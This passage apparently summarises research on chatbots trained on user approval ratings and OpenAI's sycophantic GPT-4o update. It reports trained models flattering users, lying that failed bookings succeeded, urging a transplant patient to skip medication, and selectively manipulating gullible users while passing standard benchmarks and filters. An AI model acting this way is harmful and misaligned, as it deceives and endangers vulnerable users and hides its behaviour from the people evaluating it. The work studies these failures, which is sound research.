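The chapter on choosing items has the same subject as the earlier paper by Narang and colleagues. Even with full knowledge of the objective, finding the best set is computationally hard, so the standard of comparison is a guaranteed fraction of the best possible value. The fraction depends on two curvatures between 0 and 1, κ_f for the part of the objective in which items overlap in value and κ_g for the part in which they enhance each other. Picking the best next item each time guarantees

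(1/κ_f) × (1 − e^(−(1 − κ_g)κ_f)).

With κ_f = 1 and κ_g = 0, this is about 63%, and with κ_g = 0.5 it falls to about 39%. Narang's algorithm learns the objective from noisy feedback as it runs, and the dissertation proves that its total shortfall against such a benchmark grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If users give separate feedback on the two parts, a modified rule raises the 39% to 50%.

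The introduction applies the same ideas to language models. Competing chatbot services each learn from the people who choose them, many models now train on other models' outputs, and training on human feedback makes users' reactions a direct training signal.

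## Experiments on chatbots trained to win user approval

The chatbot study began at MATS, a program in Berkeley that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. According to the study's contribution statement, Micah Carroll, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, pitched the idea to Marcus Williams and Constantin Weisser when the program started. Williams contributed most to the code and the simulated settings, and ran most of the experiments. Carroll guided the work and did most of the writing. Weisser helped with the early versions, Brendan Murphy got the training to run on several processors at once, and Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley gave high-level feedback.

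Narang was responsible for testing how harmful the trained models had become and whether bad behavior learned in one setting appeared in others. Narang wrote the code, ran the experiments, interpreted the results and wrote the paper's section on these tests. Neither the contribution statement nor Narang's homepage explains how or why Narang joined the project. The MATS page for the paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues lists Williams and Weisser as fellows of the program and Narang only as an author.

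The paper does not mention any connection to Narang's theoretical work. Its data are decision-dependent, but it cites nothing on performative prediction. The closest reference is a 2020 paper by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike on learning systems that change their own future inputs.

### Four simulated settings

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. A second language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from their point of view. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model on both groups. They repeated this process until ratings stopped rising. They had tried asking the simulated users for a thumbs up or down directly, but the simulated users were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally,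 as real users do.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the therapy setting, users describe an impulse such as gambling, theft or violence and want approval for it. One user was a pharmacist thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and added, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

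In the booking setting, users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, but users can't see that, and they tend to give low ratings when the model admits it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to question whether the user really wanted to go, or to keep asking for details without mentioning the failure. In one example, it said it had made a restaurant reservation even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

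Users in the advice setting are unsure whether to do something risky, and their choice affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, the trained model encouraged the patient to skip it. In the political setting, the model agreed with users from the start and learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

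Harmful behavior increased in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The increase was not guaranteed, even with users who rewarded such behavior, because the algorithm could reinforce only replies that the model produced, and the original model behaved almost entirely well outside the advice setting. Small differences between mostly acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the increase.

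Some of the scenarios are contrived. Real booking tools usually work, and risky choices don't reliably turn out as well as the simulated users in the advice setting reported. Williams and colleagues concede this but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. That is a fair defense of the main finding, but it means the paper's harm rates are not estimates for any real product.

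The models were also small. The researchers repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harm rose too, so the effect is not specific to Llama. They expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to show any more harm than training on one or two turns.

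### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means. Their first experiments assumed that every user was gameable, which is least realistic in the therapy setting, where many people would presumably value honest advice. They therefore mixed gameable simulated users, who gave high ratings for validation, with others who gave high ratings for appropriate advice. Each conversation came with notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

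Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to harm them while treating the rest appropriately. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a user named Mateo, one independent and one gullible, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing his anger and offered to look for its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

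A little arithmetic shows why such a small group can be enough. Let q be the probability, given everything the model can see, that a user is gameable. A harmful reply raises the expected rating when

q × (gain with a gameable user) > (1 − q) × (loss with any other user).

If there were no clues and 2% of users were gameable, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But if the notes reveal which users are gameable, q is close to 1 for those users, however rare they are.

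So the result depends on the clues, which the researchers varied in further experiments where half the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target gameable users faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. When the opening situations were identical, the model could tell users apart only as the conversation went on, and 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Because half the users were gameable in all these variations, they don't show how faint a clue would be enough when only 2% are.

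The 2% result is also the researchers' main answer to the objection that their users were simulated. They argue that the danger is real if even a small minority of people rate chatbots in this way, and that some people probably do, because people like agreement, rate replies before they see the consequences, and often can't see what the chatbot has done. Testing this on real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback produced models that misled the people judging their answers. That study supports the general mechanism, but its setting was lower-stakes and it did not show the targeting.

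### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When one user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring at a film festival, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk given the week before the paper came out, Carroll compared this to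 whack-a-mole, since the incentive remains after each bad behavior is removed.

The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, it missed much of the subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool's errors. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful after training on the remaining borderline ones. One possible explanation is that when the slightly worse of two acceptable replies keeps getting the better rating, training pushes the model further in that direction than any example it has seen. GPT-4o-mini also graded most of the final results, so the measured harm after filtering may be too low if the grader missed the same kinds of harm as the filter.

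### Narang's tests of the trained models

Narang's evaluations addressed whether a developer would notice any of this using standard tests. They used three public benchmarks:

- **Sycophancy in answers** has 1,070 quiz questions, each in four versions. One version is the plain question. In the others the user also suggests the correct answer, suggests a wrong one, or doubts the correct one. The score is based on how far these hints move the model's accuracy.
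- **Sycophancy in feedback** has 210 arguments, poems and math solutions, each in five versions. One simply asks for feedback, and in the others the user claims to like the work, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. GPT-4o-mini judges whether the feedback is more positive than in the plain version.
- **Toxicity** has 400 unfinished sentences, each of which the model completes 25 times. The score is the share of sentences for which an automated service rates at least one completion as toxic.

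The published version by Williams and colleagues gives these averages, where a higher score is worse:

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
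| Political | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The benchmarks did detect some change. Training on the therapy setting with only gameable users raised two of the three scores by half, including toxicity, which rose from 0.12 to 0.18. With 400 sentences, chance alone could easily produce a toxicity gap of up to about 0.05, so this rise is probably real. Still, a developer who saw a toxicity score of 0.18 would be unlikely to guess that the model was encouraging theft.

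The other rows are more worrying. The booking model had learned to lie, but its scores were the same as before training. The advice model scored better than the original on all three tests, and so did the therapy model with 2% gameable users, though by margins small enough to be noise. Adding safety data to the therapy model's training gave it the best scores of all for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity, but it was still harmful to its users.

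The scores may have moved so little because the harmful behavior was too narrow to appear outside the situations the model had trained on, or because the benchmarks were insensitive to it. Narang's second set of experiments helped to distinguish between these explanations by testing each trained model in settings it had not trained on. The behavior carried over easily to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to a different setting. In the most striking case, the model trained to give advice consistently lied about bookings.

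Williams and colleagues do not explain how that happened. Both settings reward a model for leaving out bad news, such as the risk of a choice or a failed booking, so the model may have learned a general habit of telling users what pleases them. The training may also have undone some of the original safety training, which would make lying more likely everywhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The charts for these tests show the ratings each model earned and don't measure harm directly, and the finding about lies comes from a qualitative look at the conversations.

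The benchmarks probably missed the behavior because nothing in them triggers it. They ask the model to answer quiz questions, comment on poems and complete sentences, and none of them involves a person in difficulty who wants approval. The results count against the other explanation, that the behavior was too narrow to detect. The researchers compare the learned behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only after a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this behavior arose from ordinary training on ratings.

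In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether the benchmarks would reveal the harm if the prompts included a gameable user's profile. The researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse, and said they would try it. The main text of the published paper does not report such a test. If they were right, testers could make the benchmarks much more useful with little effort by adding a range of invented user profiles. But the profiles would have to include the right traits, and the experiment with favorite colors suggests that these could be almost anything. The researchers expected profile-based tests to catch some of the harmful behavior but not all of it.

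A language model can also review samples of the chatbot's conversations from training. This worked for the obvious harm in the therapy and political settings, but was less reliable for the subtler behavior in the other two. Outside testers couldn't do this without access to the kinds of conversation used in training.

### The models' written reasoning

Narang also did the first exploratory work on the models' reasoning, which they wrote in a private "scratchpad" before replying. The contribution statement does not specify how much of that early work went into the final analysis of a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users.

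With gameable users, the model nearly always presented its harmful advice as good for them. One user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it again to stay awake at work. The model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and then encouraged him to take the drug. It advised against the drug when the user was otherwise identical but had healthier traits. When the researchers asked in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the model answered that it never was.

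Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with how people build arguments for what they already want to do. It is surprising because the training had not used written reasoning. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Their prompt is another reason for caution because it made the model question its own motives repeatedly. They used it because gentler prompts had led only to vague explanations.

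### The authors' position and the GPT-4o update

In their ethics statement, Williams and colleagues write that "we do not advocate for the optimization of *user* feedback", and hope their work will count as evidence against it. They expect companies to keep doing it for financial reasons unless outside rules or obvious harms stop them. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. The statement is the joint position of six authors and does not give Narang's individual view.

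A real case followed within six months, when OpenAI released an update on April 25, 2025 that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

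OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they can favor agreeable answers.

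This supports the simulated study, since the ratings came from real people using a real product. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. The company also did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

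OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the signals from users were positive. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, and it promised to add one. Narang's results suggest that such a test could help catch widespread flattery, since one of the two sycophancy scores rose for the political model and for the therapy model whose users were all gameable. But a model that behaves badly with only 2% of its users could easily pass the same test.
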